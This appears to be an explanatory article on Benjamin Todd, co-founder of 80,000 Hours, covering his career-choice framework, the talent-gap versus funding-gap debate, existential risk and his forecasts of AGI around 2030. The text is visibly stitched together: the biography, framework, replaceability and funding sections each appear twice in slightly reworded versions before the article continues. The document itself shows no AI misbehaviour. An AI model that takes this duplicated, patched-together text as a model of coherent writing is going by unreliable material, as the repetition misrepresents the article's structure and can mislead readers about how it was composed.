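# Benjamin Todd on AGI timelines and careers in AI safety

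## Who is Benjamin Todd, and how did his career advice come to centre on AI?

Benjamin Todd writes about careers and artificial intelligence (AI). He co-founded 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on using their careers to do good and is named after the rough number of hours in a career. Todd studied physics and philosophy at Oxford, where he and the philosopher William MacAskill started the project with a few others in 2011. He led it for ten years, and it grew to more than fifty staff and four million readers a year, according to his publisher's biography (Penguin Random House, *Benjamin Todd*). 80,000 Hours (2022) announced in May 2022 that Howie Lempel would take over as chief executive and that Todd would become president, without set duties. Todd wrote that he had grown less excited about overseeing parts of the operation. He now writes mainly about advanced AI, including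 the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks better than humans, arrives by about 2030.

Todd's work belongs to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of time or money, and then do it. When he joined, AI safety (technical, policy and organisational work to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI) was a minor interest within the movement. The reason it came to dominate his advice has a lot to do with the question of whether a good cause is short of money or short of people.

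### The framework

At school, Todd's cause was climate change. In an oral history that 80,000 Hours recorded in June 2022, he remembered turning UN climate panel reports into posters for the school walls and convincing no one. At Oxford he heard the philosopher Toby Ord talk about charity. Ord said that Britain's health service will pay about £20,000 for one year of healthy life, then showed ways to buy the same year for a tenth of that price, a hundredth, and perhaps even a thousandth. About a week later Todd signed Ord's pledge to give away 10% of his income, the first person outside the founders' circle to do so after the launch. He also inferred that if some charities do a thousand times more good than others, some careers presumably do too.

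The career guide he went on to write is an attempt to make that inference usable. It asks how pressing a problem is, how much a given role would let someone contribute to solving it, and how well the person fits the role. Alongside these it counts career capital, meaning the skills, contacts, credentials and savings that raise a person's later ability to help. "Pressing" has three parts of its own, scale, tractability and neglectedness, and they fit together as a product:

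good done per extra worker = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra worker)

The first bracket is scale, the second is tractability, and the third is neglectedness. They are defined so that the units cancel. An extra worker is a much larger percentage increase in a field of fifty people than in a field of a million.

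Because the factors multiply, a big difference in one can outweigh moderate differences in the others. Suppose a civil servant is choosing between two posts. The first deals with a problem ten times as pressing, but she would have half the influence there and be half as good at the work. She would still do 10 × ½ × ½ = 2.5 times as much good in the first post. The two would tie if she were only a fifth as good at the work, so fit can cancel a large advantage in the choice of problem, but only if it is very poor.

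Todd returned to Ord's thousandfold figure in a 2023 review of the studies he could find on how much solutions to social problems vary in effectiveness. His guess was much lower: in a field with decent data, using the data to pick the best solutions is perhaps three to ten times better than picking at random. Part of the difference is statistical noise, since the programme with the best measured result has usually also benefited from luck in the measurement. The rest arises because a random pick can turn out to be the best programme, which raises the average. Suppose nine programmes do 1 unit of good per pound and a tenth does 31. The best is 31 times better than a typical one, but a random pick yields 4 units on average, so choosing the best is a little under eight times better than picking at random. These gains are still large, and they multiply with gains from choosing a better problem.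 A tenfold gain from the problem and a threefold gain from the solution make a thirtyfold gain overall.

### Replaceability and earning to give

In February 2011 Todd and MacAskill gave a joint talk in Oxford on which careers do the most good. In the first half, MacAskill argued for earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the income. In the second half, Todd said that research, policy and advocacy might be even better, but by his own account nobody remembered that part. Perhaps six of the 20 or 25 people present changed their careers completely.

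The case for earning to give relied on replaceability, the degree to which someone else would have done the same work if you had not taken the job. If a surgeon performs 300 operations a year and the runner-up for her post would have performed 290, she adds only ten. But if a banker gives away half her salary, nearly the whole donation is extra, because the runner-up for her job would almost certainly have kept the money. Ord had explained this to Todd early on, and the writer Brian Tomasik had already set out similar ideas on his blog.

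With help from Oxford University's press office, the group pitched newspapers and broadcasters the claim that bankers who donate can do more good than doctors or charity workers, and MacAskill went on BBC Radio 4's *Today* programme. They had no website, so they wrote one overnight. The publicity worked, but it left people thinking that 80,000 Hours existed to send graduates into banking. Todd told 80,000 Hours that this confusion lasted until 2015 or 2016 and was a major drawback, and that giving the same talks on campuses without the media campaign might have brought in nearly as many serious recruits.

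By 2015 he also thought the reasoning itself had put too much weight on replaceability. The runner-up surgeon takes another post and does good there, and whoever she displaces moves along too, so some of the benefit remains. Employers don't always have a fixed number of places either, and a strong extra applicant sometimes leads to an extra hire. In some fields there is no adequate runner-up at all. 80,000 Hours pointed out in the notes to a November 2020 podcast with Todd that replaceability depends heavily on how ability is spread among the applicants. In a large pool, the best candidate is easy to replace if the top few are nearly equal, but very hard to replace if ability has a long tail and she is far out on it.

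### Money or people?

In November 2015, Todd published *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* with 80,000 Hours, about fields where a job has no adequate runner-up. He called the movement's habit of thinking in terms of donations one of its "more serious mistakes". He defined a cause as having a talent gap when adding a paid worker with a particular skill would produce much more progress than adding money equal to that worker's salary. A funding gap is the reverse, where money is the main shortage.

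AI safety was one of his examples. Elon Musk had recently given $10 million for research through the Future of Life Institute, and Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, had added $1 million, which it estimated would fund the remaining good proposals. Todd knew of other funders, including billionaires, who wanted to pay safety researchers but thought there were too few. He doubted that higher salaries would help much, because the skills took years to acquire and few people wanted the work. He added in a footnote that donors cannot just hire able computer scientists who do not care about the problem, because progress on AI risk is hard to monitor.

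He also answered a forum post which had proposed that 50–80% of the movement should earn to give. The post used the example of the Against Malaria Foundation, which needs only a handful of staff and can absorb millions. Todd replied that the charity evaluator GiveWell had selected the foundation precisely because it could absorb money, so it was not a representative example. He still recommended earning to give to some people, such as those with an outstanding fit for a very high-paying job or no settled view on which cause to back, and he thought the campaign against factory farming was short of money. Overall, though, he expected the shortage of people to get worse over the next two to five years and perhaps to last indefinitely.

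The evidence was weaker than the confidence placed in it. Much of it came from conversations with people who ran organisations. 80,000 Hours also asked four professors of biomedical research how much yearly funding they would trade for an especially good researcher. The lowest answer was around £100,000 and two were in the millions, which is suggestive, but the sample was very small. From 2017, 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism surveyed organisations in the movement about what a recent hire was worth to them, and the answers were very large sums. In the 2019 round, the organisations rated their shortage of talent at 3 out of 5 and their shortage of funding at 1.

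Readers concluded that the jobs must be easy to get. In May 2018 a forum post, *EA doesn't have a talent gap*, objected that the balance differs by cause, and that anyone who puts global poverty first has good reason to earn to give. Todd conceded this and other points in November 2018, in 80,000 Hours' *Think twice before talking about talent gaps*. He now wrote that fields lack specific skills, and hardly ever lack "talent" in general. The narrower the skills an employer needs, the fewer people have them, so a gap may be evidence that most readers *cannot* easily help. The survey answers had also misled people. An organisation may pay a lot to keep someone it has already found and trained, yet not make hiring its priority, because a new search takes time and can fail. Raising pay to attract staff is also more expensive than it looks. If ten people earn the same and all of them need a 10%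 rise so that an eleventh will join, the eleventh costs about twice the old salary.

For some readers the correction came too late. Early in 2019 a pseudonymous applicant published *After one year of applying for EA jobs*, an account of 20 applications and no offers. The applicant had withdrawn from three, and one of the other 17 was to an employer that decided to hire nobody. The applications took seven to eight weeks of full-time work. The writer had ranked 16th of about 6,000 German medical students and had eight peer-reviewed publications. The applicant wrote that the movement seemed to be saying it needed people, "capable people. Not you." Others replied with similar stories.

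Arden Koehler (2019) replied that April in *Thoughts on 80,000 Hours’ research that might help with job-search frustrations*. She was writing articles for 80,000 Hours under contract but was giving her own views. She argued that most people's best roles are outside organisations that call themselves effective altruist, and that 80,000 Hours over-represents those organisations because it knows them best. She urged readers to rank the options open to them personally and to stop imagining a single list of the world's best careers. One commenter, Michael Plant, thought her position was inconsistent, since advice that some careers do more good than others implies some kind of list.

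Koehler's reply is sensible advice, but it does not fully answer the complaint. The person who had run Open Philanthropy's 2018 recruitment of research analysts made a more damaging concession in the comments under the original post. He wrote that plenty of strong people had applied, but his organisation's ability to put them to use was weak. If he is right, these employers were short of management, and "talent gap" was the wrong name for the problem. The problem has persisted. *Thank You For Your Time*, a later study of job seekers, described its core as demand for "high impact" jobs exceeding supply, and people were still posting advice for repeatedly rejected applicants in September 2025.

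In 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (July 2021), Todd estimated that donors had committed around $46 billion to effective altruist causes, a stock that had grown by about 37% a year since 2015, and that they were giving away about $420 million a year. He attributed the jump in committed funds to soaring asset prices and the creation of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had promised much of his fortune to the movement. In 2015, Todd had calculated that spending down Open Philanthropy's $8 billion over 40 years would take $600 million a year, $400 million of it to keep pace with a 5% return. The same calculation for $46 billion gives about $3.5 billion a year, roughly eight times what donors were giving.

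He called this a "funding overhang" and asked for megaprojects, ventures that could grow to spend around $100 million a year well. In October, in a London talk, *The growth of effective altruism*, Todd (2021) urged the movement to think bigger. With so much unspent money, a project that could use a great deal of it became more valuable than a very cheap one that could not grow, even if it did less good per dollar. This reasoning was sound as long as the money existed, but a good part of it turned out not to when FTX collapsed in November 2022.

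By the end of 2024, Todd thought money had become scarcer than people in at least one field, AI safety. On 21 December he published a post on good funding opportunities in the field, observing that its community had grown rapidly since ChatGPT appeared but that funding did not seem to have kept pace. He went further in a May 2026 interview for 80,000 Hours' podcast, saying that anyone who thinks AI risks come first "should also donate to them". He had noticed that some people rank AI as the most pressing cause but donate to malaria nets. He accepted that money and labour can be worth different amounts in different fields, but said the gap has to be extreme before it makes sense to work on one cause and give to another.

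His example was METR, a non-profit that measures how capable AI systems are. Its staff had told him they had around 30 amazing projects and the capacity for one or two in the next quarter. In 2015 that would have been a clear example of a talent gap. Todd now presents it as a reason to give, because METR needs computing power for its experiments and competes for engineers who could earn huge salaries building more capable AI. In 2015 he doubted that pay could produce researchers who did not exist. The researchers now exist and other people are paying them, so money can do more. He still rates changing career above donating for those who can do it. As of September 2026, 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to reduce AI risk* lists earning to give among the "other top paths", below nine that concern AI.

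### Existential risk and the long run

Todd's case for prioritising AI starts from existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. He assesses it using the same three factors as the rest of his framework. The scale is large because extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent all future generations. The problem is likely to be neglected because future people cannot vote or buy anything, so there is little political or commercial incentive to protect them. He also thinks people can take concrete steps to reduce particular risks, including those from AI.

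The scale argument is strongest for someone who accepts longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Someone who thinks it is no loss if possible people never exist will discount most of that scale, but the billions of people alive today are still enough to matter if the risk this century is more than tiny. Tractability seems to me the weaker part of the case.

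## Who is Benjamin Todd, and how did his career advice come to centre on AI?

Benjamin Todd writes about careers and artificial intelligence (AI) and co-founded 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on how to do good with their careers. The name refers to the rough number of hours in a career. Todd studied physics and philosophy at Oxford, where he and the philosopher William MacAskill started the project with a few others in 2011, and he led it for ten years. It grew to more than fifty staff and four million readers a year, according to his biography on his publisher's site, Penguin Random House's *Benjamin Todd*. 80,000 Hours (2022) announced in May that Howie Lempel would take over as chief executive and that Todd would become president, without set duties. Todd wrote that he had grown less excited about overseeing parts of the operation. 80,000 Hours (2024) named Niel Bowerman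 as the next chief executive in January. Todd now writes mainly about advanced AI, including the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks better than humans, arrives by about 2030.

Todd's work is part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and carry out the ways of doing the most good with a given amount of time or money. When he joined, AI safety (technical, policy and organisational work to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI) was a minor interest within the movement. The question of whether a good cause is short of money or short of people had a lot to do with why AI safety came to dominate his advice.

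### The framework

At school, Todd's cause was climate change. In an oral history that 80,000 Hours recorded in June 2022, he recalled turning reports from the UN climate panel into posters for the school walls and convincing no one. At Oxford he heard the philosopher Toby Ord give a talk on charity. Ord said that Britain's health service will pay about £20,000 for one year of healthy life, then showed ways of buying the same year for a tenth of that, a hundredth, and perhaps even a thousandth. About a week later Todd signed Ord's pledge to give away 10% of his income, the first person outside the founders' circle to do so after the launch. He also reasoned that if some charities do a thousand times more good than others, some careers presumably do too.

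The career guide he went on to write is an attempt to make that inference usable. It asks how pressing a problem is, how much a given role would let someone contribute to solving it, and how well the person fits the role. Alongside these it counts career capital, meaning the skills, contacts, credentials and savings that raise a person's later ability to help. "Pressing" has three parts of its own, scale, tractability and neglectedness, and they fit together as a product:

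good done per extra worker = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra worker)

The first bracket is scale, the second tractability, and the third neglectedness. They are defined this way so that the units cancel. An extra worker is a much larger percentage increase in a field of fifty people than in a field of a million.

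Because the factors multiply, a big difference in one can outweigh moderate differences in the rest. Suppose a civil servant is choosing between two posts. The first deals with a problem ten times as pressing, but she would have half the influence there and be half as good at the work. She would still do 10 × ½ × ½ = 2.5 times as much good in the first post. If she were only a fifth as good at the work there, she would do equal good in either post, so her fit has to be very poor to cancel a large advantage in the choice of problem.

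Todd returned to Ord's thousandfold figure in a 2023 review of the studies he could find on how much solutions to social problems vary in effectiveness. He arrived at a much smaller figure, guessing that in a field with decent data, using the data to pick the best solutions is perhaps three to ten times better than picking at random. Part of the difference is due to statistical noise, since the programme with the best measured result usually also benefited from luck in the measurement. The rest arises because a random pick has some chance of landing on the best programme, which raises its average. If nine out of ten programmes do 1 unit of good per pound and the tenth does 31, the best is 31 times better than a typical one. But a random pick yields 4 units on average, so picking the best is only a little under eight times better than picking at random. Even a threefold gain from choosing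 a better solution is still large, because combined with a tenfold gain from choosing a better problem, it makes a thirtyfold gain.

### Replaceability and earning to give

In February 2011 Todd and MacAskill gave a joint talk in Oxford on which careers do the most good. MacAskill took the first half and argued for earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the income. Todd took the second half, on how research, policy and advocacy might be even better, but by his own account nobody remembered that part. Perhaps six of the 20 or 25 people present changed their careers completely.

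The case for earning to give relied on replaceability, the degree to which someone else would have done the same work if you hadn't taken the job. If a surgeon performs 300 operations a year and the runner-up for her post would have performed 290, she adds only ten. But when a banker gives away half her salary, nearly the whole donation is extra, because the runner-up for her job would almost certainly have kept the money. Ord had explained replaceability to Todd early on, and the writer Brian Tomasik had already set out similar ideas on his blog.

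With help from an Oxford press officer, the group pitched the media the claim that bankers who donate can do more good than doctors or charity workers, and MacAskill went on BBC Radio 4's *Today* programme. They had no website, so they wrote one overnight. The campaign attracted attention, but for years afterwards people thought 80,000 Hours existed to send graduates into banking. Todd told 80,000 Hours that this confusion lasted until 2015 or 2016 and was a major downside, and that the same campus talks without the media campaign might have brought in nearly as many serious recruits.

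By 2015 he also thought the reasoning itself had relied too heavily on replaceability. The runner-up surgeon takes another post and does good there, and whoever she displaces also moves to another job, so some of the benefit remains at the end of the chain. Employers sometimes make an additional hire when a strong candidate applies, and some fields have no adequate runner-up. Replaceability also depends on how ability is spread among the applicants, as 80,000 Hours noted alongside a November 2020 podcast with Todd: in a large pool, the best candidate is easy to replace if the top few are nearly equal, but very hard to replace if ability has a long tail and she is far out on it.

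### Money or people?

In November 2015, Todd published *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* with 80,000 Hours, about fields that lack an adequate runner-up for a job. He called the movement's habit of thinking in donations one of its "more serious mistakes". By his definition, a cause has a talent gap when adding a paid worker with a particular skill would produce much more progress than adding money equal to that worker's salary. It has a funding gap when the reverse is true and money is the main shortage.

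AI safety was one of his examples. Elon Musk had recently given $10 million for research through the Future of Life Institute, and Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, had added $1 million, its estimate of what the remaining good proposals needed. Todd knew of other funders, including billionaires, who wanted to pay safety researchers but thought there were too few of them. He doubted that higher salaries would help much, since the skills took years to acquire and few people wanted the work. He added in a footnote that donors cannot just hire able computer scientists who do not care about the problem, because progress on AI risk is hard to monitor.

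He also disagreed with a forum post which had proposed that 50–80% of the movement should earn to give. The post used as its example the Against Malaria Foundation, which needs a handful of staff and can absorb millions. He replied that the charity evaluator GiveWell had selected the foundation because it could absorb money, so the example was bound to favour earning to give. Todd still recommended earning to give to some people, such as those with an outstanding fit for a very high-paying job or no settled view on which cause to back, and he thought the campaign against factory farming was short of money. Overall, though, he expected the shortage of people to get worse over the next two to five years and perhaps to last indefinitely.

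The evidence was weaker than the confident claims suggested. Much of it came from conversations with people who ran organisations. When 80,000 Hours asked four professors of biomedical research how much yearly funding they would trade for an especially good researcher, the lowest answer was around £100,000 and two were in the millions. These answers are suggestive, but the sample is very small. From 2017, 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism surveyed organisations in the effective altruism movement about how much a recent hire was worth to them, and the organisations gave very large sums. In the 2019 survey, they rated their shortage of talent at 3 out of 5 and their shortage of funding at 1.

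Many readers concluded that the jobs must be easy to get. In May 2018 a forum post, *EA doesn't have a talent gap*, objected that the balance differs between causes, and that anyone who puts global poverty first has good reason to earn to give. Todd conceded this in *Think twice before talking about talent gaps*, published by 80,000 Hours that November. He also wrote that fields lack specific skills and rarely lack "talent" in general. The more specific the skills an employer needs, the fewer people have them, so a gap may be evidence that most readers cannot easily help. The survey answers had also misled people. An organisation may pay a lot to keep someone it has already found and trained, yet not make hiring its priority, because a new search takes time and can fail. Raising pay to attract someone can also cost much more than that person's salary. If ten people earn the same and all of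 them need a 10% rise so that an eleventh will join, the eleventh costs about twice the old salary.

The correction came too late for some readers. Early in 2019 a pseudonymous applicant published *After one year of applying for EA jobs*, an account of 20 applications and no offers. The writer had ranked 16th of about 6,000 German medical students and had eight peer-reviewed publications. The applications took seven to eight weeks of full-time work. The applicant broke off three of them and failed in the other 17, including one with an employer that decided to hire nobody. The applicant wrote that the movement's message seemed to be that it needed "capable people. Not you." Others replied with similar stories.

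Arden Koehler (2019) replied that April in *Thoughts on 80,000 Hours’ research that might help with job-search frustrations*, speaking for herself although she was writing articles for 80,000 Hours under contract. She argued that most people's best roles are outside organisations that call themselves effective altruist, and that 80,000 Hours over-represents those organisations simply because it knows them best. She urged readers to rank the options open to them personally instead of imagining a single list of the world's best careers. One commenter, Michael Plant, thought her position was inconsistent, because advice that some careers do more good than others implies some kind of list.

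Koehler's reply is sensible as advice, but it does not quite meet the complaint. A more damaging concession came in the comments under the original post, from the person who had run Open Philanthropy's 2018 recruitment of research analysts. Plenty of strong people had applied, he wrote, and his organisation's ability to put them to use was weak. If that is right, the scarce thing was management, and "talent gap" was the wrong name for what these employers were short of. The problem has not gone away. A later study of job seekers, *Thank You For Your Time*, located the core of it in demand for "high impact" jobs outstripping supply, and in September 2025 the movement's forum was still carrying advice under titles like *Rejected from all the “EA” Jobs you applied for?*

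In 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (July 2021), Todd estimated that donors had committed around $46 billion to effective altruism, a total that had grown by about 37% a year since 2015, and that they were giving away about $420 million a year. He attributed the increase in committed funds to soaring asset prices and the creation of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had promised much of his fortune to the movement. In 2015, Todd had calculated that spending down Open Philanthropy's $8 billion over 40 years would take $600 million a year, $400 million of it just to keep pace with a 5% return. By the same calculation, spending down $46 billion would take about $3.5 billion a year, roughly eight times what donors were giving.

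He called this a "funding overhang". As a remedy, he asked for megaprojects, ventures that could grow to spend something like $100 million a year well. In an October talk in London, *The growth of effective altruism*, Todd (2021) urged the movement to aim higher. With so much money unspent, a project that could use a great deal of it became more valuable than a very cheap one that could not grow, even if the larger project did less good per dollar. This reasoning was fine as long as the money was real, but a good part of it turned out not to be when FTX collapsed in November 2022.

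By the end of 2024, Todd saw a shortage of money rather than people in at least one field. On 21 December he published a post on good funding opportunities in AI safety, observing that the community had grown rapidly since ChatGPT appeared but that funding did not seem to have kept pace. In a May 2026 interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, he went further, saying that anyone who thinks AI risks come first "should also donate to them". He had noticed people who rank AI as the most pressing cause but donate to malaria nets. He accepted that money and labour can be worth different amounts in different fields, but said the gap has to be extreme before it makes sense to work on one cause and give to another.

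He gave the example of METR, a non-profit that measures how capable AI systems are. Its staff had told him they had around 30 amazing projects and the capacity for one or two in the next quarter. In 2015 that would have been a clear case of a talent gap. Todd now presents it as a reason to give, because METR needs computing power for its experiments and competes for engineers who could earn huge salaries building more capable AI. He once doubted that higher pay could produce researchers who did not exist, but he now thinks money can do more because those researchers exist and are being paid by others. He still rates changing career above donating for people who can make the change. As of September 2026, 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to reduce AI risk* lists earning to give among the "other top paths", below nine careers that concern AI.

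### Existential risk, and the choice of 2015–16

Todd's case for why AI matters so much starts from existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. He assesses it by the same three factors as the rest of his framework. The scale is the deaths of everyone alive plus the loss of every generation that would have followed. Neglect is to be expected because future people cannot vote or buy anything, so governments and markets have little reason to protect them. He also thinks there are concrete ways to address particular risks, including AI.

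The scale argument is strongest for someone who accepts longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Someone who thinks it is no loss if possible people never exist will reject most of that scale, but the billions of people alive today are enough to matter if the risk this century is more than tiny. The case for tractability is weaker. Todd himself reported in 2015 that some funders doubted AI safety research could make progress at all and wanted someone to show that it could.

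Longtermists also differ over method, and Todd discussed the varieties of longtermism on the organisation's podcast in 2020. Targeted work addresses a specific danger, such as AI or an engineered pandemic. Broad work tries to make the world better able to handle whatever happens, for example by improving institutions or increasing the number of capable people who want to help. Targeted work has the advantage of usually being more neglected, but it is wasted if it addresses the wrong danger. Broad work is useful even if people guess wrong about which dangers matter, though much of it overlaps with what governments and universities already do.

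He has also written about coordination, the idea that people with shared goals should divide the work by comparative advantage instead of each choosing as if alone. His own career began this way. A friend with better earning prospects joined the trading firm Jane Street and donated enough to cover several salaries, while Todd ran a new organisation, which suited him better. 80,000 Hours also warns that well-meant projects can do accidental harm, for instance by creating a lasting bad first impression of a young field. The banker headlines had a similar effect on 80,000 Hours.

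By 2015 or 2016 Todd could see the case for working on AI directly. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had recently come out, OpenAI had just started, and DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol, which he took as a sign that deep learning was working. 80,000 Hours put out what he calls a "mini call to action", but he did not act on it himself. He told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that he had thought building effective altruism suited his skills better, and that he was still very uncertain about AI. A community of people who wanted to do good in general could switch causes if another turned out to be more pressing, and each recruit multiplied his own effort. This multiplier effect was also why he chose 80,000 Hours over finance or a PhD in climate economics in 2012.

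His uncertainty shows in the November 2015 post, which lists AI risk researchers as one need among many, along with people who could get 100,000 malaria nets distributed in Africa and people who understood the US military. As his expected date for AGI drew closer, the indirect route appealed to him less, and for the last few years he has worked on AI himself. 80,000 Hours (2025) has likewise narrowed its main focus to AGI. "I almost wish I'd followed that advice more myself," he said of the call to action. Many who did follow it now hold senior posts in safety research teams, non-profits and governments.

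## Why does he think AGI could arrive by about 2030, and how have his forecasts done?

Todd published his main argument in March 2025 and revised it as 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* in October 2026. In both versions, he looks for the causes of recent progress, asks whether they will continue, and extends the measured trends a few years. He expects growth in computing power and research staff to slow after about 2028, so a lot depends on what AI can do by then. In the revision, he puts the chance of AGI by 2035 above 50% and says that putting the chance before 2030 below 10% is overconfident.

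Todd's definition of AGI has since become stricter. In the audio edition of the first version of *The Case for AGI by 2030*, he took AGI to mean systems that match humans at almost all knowledge work. He now requires them to outperform humans. He has also raised his projection for the next few years from AI that completes multi-week projects on its own to AI that completes multi-month ones.

### Four drivers

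Todd's first driver is pretraining. A developer feeds text into a neural network, which predicts what comes next. An algorithm then measures the error and adjusts the network's parameters (billions of internal numbers) to make the next prediction slightly better, repeating this process over trillions of pieces of data. Each tenfold increase in computing power ("compute") has brought a steady gain on many tests, a pattern researchers call a scaling law.

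The compute used to train AI models has grown about fourfold a year. Meanwhile, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen tenfold every two years, or roughly threefold a year. Todd multiplies the two:

4 (more compute) × 3 (better use of it) = 12 times more effective compute a year

Five years at that rate gives 12⁵, or about 250,000. That is close to the 300,000-fold increase he counts between GPT-2, which could barely stay on topic for a couple of paragraphs, and GPT-4, released in 2023. A second increase of the same size would therefore arrive in about 2028. The threefold figure is the less certain of the two, because an efficiency gain on one task or at one scale may not carry over to much larger models. If only 1.5x a year carried over, the five-year increase would be about 8,000-fold. Todd added in October 2026 that pretraining had slowed somewhat because companies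 had found better uses for their compute.

The main one was reinforcement learning. Developers give a pretrained model a problem with a checkable answer, such as a maths puzzle, and have it write out a chain of reasoning. If the answer is right, they adjust the parameters to make that kind of reasoning more likely. Before 2023 the chains went wrong too often for this to work. In 2024 OpenAI applied the method to GPT-4o and produced o1. It scored 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that people with PhDs in the field can mostly answer but others mostly can't, even with Google. GPT-4 had done only slightly better than random guessing. The method also generates training data, because a developer can have a model attempt 100,000 problems, keep the correct solutions and train the next model on them.

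In 2025 Todd thought companies could scale up reinforcement learning a great deal. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had spent only about $1 million of compute on it for its R1 model, and the largest companies could afford a thousand times as much. By October 2026 reinforcement learning took up most training compute, so it can now grow only as fast as total training compute does, and some of the acceleration since 2024 may have been a one-off.

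A model can also think for longer about each question. Todd estimates that GPT-4o could think usefully for about a minute and o1 for about an hour. He counts 10,000 tokens (short pieces of text) as an hour of human thought. In September 2026 OpenAI's models solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a $1 million reward. They produced over 100 billion tokens to solve it, which is more than a thousand years of thinking at the same rate. Developers can then train a new model to give such answers immediately, let that model think for longer, and repeat.

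The last driver is agent scaffolding, software that gives a reasoning model a memory and tools such as a web browser. The model makes a plan, acts, stores the result and revises the plan, until it reaches the goal or finds that it can't. Todd wrote in 2025 that agents "already work a bit", and he wrote in the revision that they started to work a lot in 2026.

Small gains in reliability make a big difference to agents. Booking a hotel takes tens of steps. If it takes 20, and one failed step ruins the booking, the chance of success is:

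- at 90% reliability per step, 0.90²⁰ ≈ 12%
- at 99% reliability per step, 0.99²⁰ ≈ 82%

The same calculation shows how task length can grow quickly as reliability improves. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time can complete about 22 steps before its overall success rate falls below 80%. At 99.9%, it can complete about 220. Real agents do better when they catch their own mistakes, and worse when they misunderstand the task at the start and get every later step wrong.

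Todd expects at least one further driver by 2030, since researchers have recently found a new one every year or two.

### Extending the trends

His first extrapolation uses revenue. In autumn 2026 frontier AI companies were earning about $100 billion a year, and the figure had grown more than threefold a year for over four years. Four more years of tripling would give:

$100 billion × 3⁴ = $8.1 trillion

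Todd thinks AI would be close to doing most remote work at the $10 trillion level. Tripling every year would get there in 4.2 years, near the end of 2030. But growth has been speeding up, from 3x in 2024 to 4.7x in 2025 and 5.5x in the first nine months of 2026. At the latest rate, reaching $10 trillion would take about 2.7 years.

The $10 trillion mark is only an order-of-magnitude guess, as Todd says in a footnote for 80,000 Hours. He reasons that $100 trillion is nearly the whole world economy, $1 trillion seems too low, and white-collar wages are about a quarter of world output. The exact figure has a limited effect on the forecast, because if revenue triples every year, a mark three times higher adds only one year. A bigger problem is that the extrapolation partly assumes its conclusion. Revenue can keep tripling past $1 trillion only if AI takes on a lot of work that it can't do now,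 and Todd accepts that growth would slow if capabilities stalled. Revenue is also an imprecise measure of what AI can do. Firms adopt new tools slowly, and automation lowers prices, so AI might replace $25 trillion of labour and still earn $10 trillion or less.

So far, revenue has beaten the companies' own projections. In the comments on the 2025 forum version, *The case for AGI by 2030*, one reader noted that OpenAI expected only about $100–120 billion in revenue in 2029. Todd admitted that this was hard to reconcile with AGI arriving soon, and suggested that OpenAI thought investors would not believe a higher number. Another reader asked whether that meant OpenAI was telling the truth about AGI but lying about revenue. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic together were already earning at a rate of $100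 billion a year by July 2026.

The second extrapolation uses METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. METR's tasks come from coding, cybersecurity and AI research. In September 2026 the best models could do tasks of over 16 hours at a 50% success rate, but only about three hours at 80%. The horizon doubled every seven months before 2024 and has doubled every four months since. A working month is about 167 hours, so:

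167 ÷ 3 ≈ 56, which is 5.8 doublings, or 23 months at four months each

That gives month-long tasks in August 2028 and year-long tasks in late 2029. If the doubling time went back to seven months, the dates would be early 2030 and early 2032. Todd thinks a model that can do month-long tasks may be nearly as productive as a human machine-learning engineer, and a company could run millions of copies of it.

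### The objection from messy work

Todd thinks the best objection is that AI will become superhuman at well-defined tasks, including much of maths and coding, but may still do badly at long, ill-defined tasks that need a lot of context. Nobody can check the results of such tasks quickly, so reinforcement learning gets little feedback, and the training data contains few examples. Most professional jobs involve a lot of this work. If coding is half of an engineer's job and AI makes it ten times faster, her work still takes 55% as long as before (0.5 + 0.05), so her output rises to only about 1.8 times what it was. If AI stays like this, companies will run out of things to automate once they have automated the checkable work. Revenue will then level off, and investment will fall before AI learns the rest.

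He replies that AI is improving at messy work too, from a lower starting point. METR has found similar rates of progress on the messier tasks in its suite. When answers can't be checked exactly, a developer can have one model grade another's, since judging a strategy is easier than devising one. Todd also quotes the hedge fund manager Ken Griffin, who said in January 2026 that AI's output was garbage after the first few sentences. By May, Griffin said that agents did in hours or days what had taken people with finance PhDs weeks or months.

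This is the weakest part of Todd's case. Griffin is one customer, and METR has to be able to score even its messier tasks. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, industry insiders hoped during 2025 that gains in maths and coding would spread to messier work, but the reasoning models mostly disappointed them.

The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks forecasters should stop extrapolating benchmarks now that they have data from real work. One of the extrapolations he links to is Todd's. In his view, benchmark designers choose clear-cut tasks because they need ones a machine can grade. OpenAI and Google have published data on how their models perform on work inside the companies, where the horizons are far shorter. Naam reconstructs the METR trend from ECI, an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles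 from many benchmarks. For 1 September 2026 he gets 26.7 hours at 80% success. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's, which puts those estimates at about 12 and 9 minutes. When he uses the same models on both sides of the comparison, the ratios are still 33 and 41.

The comparison is flawed because Naam has almost no data from Anthropic, which may be ahead. Some real requests may also be impossible, and if 15% are, a model has to complete 94% of the others to reach the 80% threshold. He responds to both points in an addendum.

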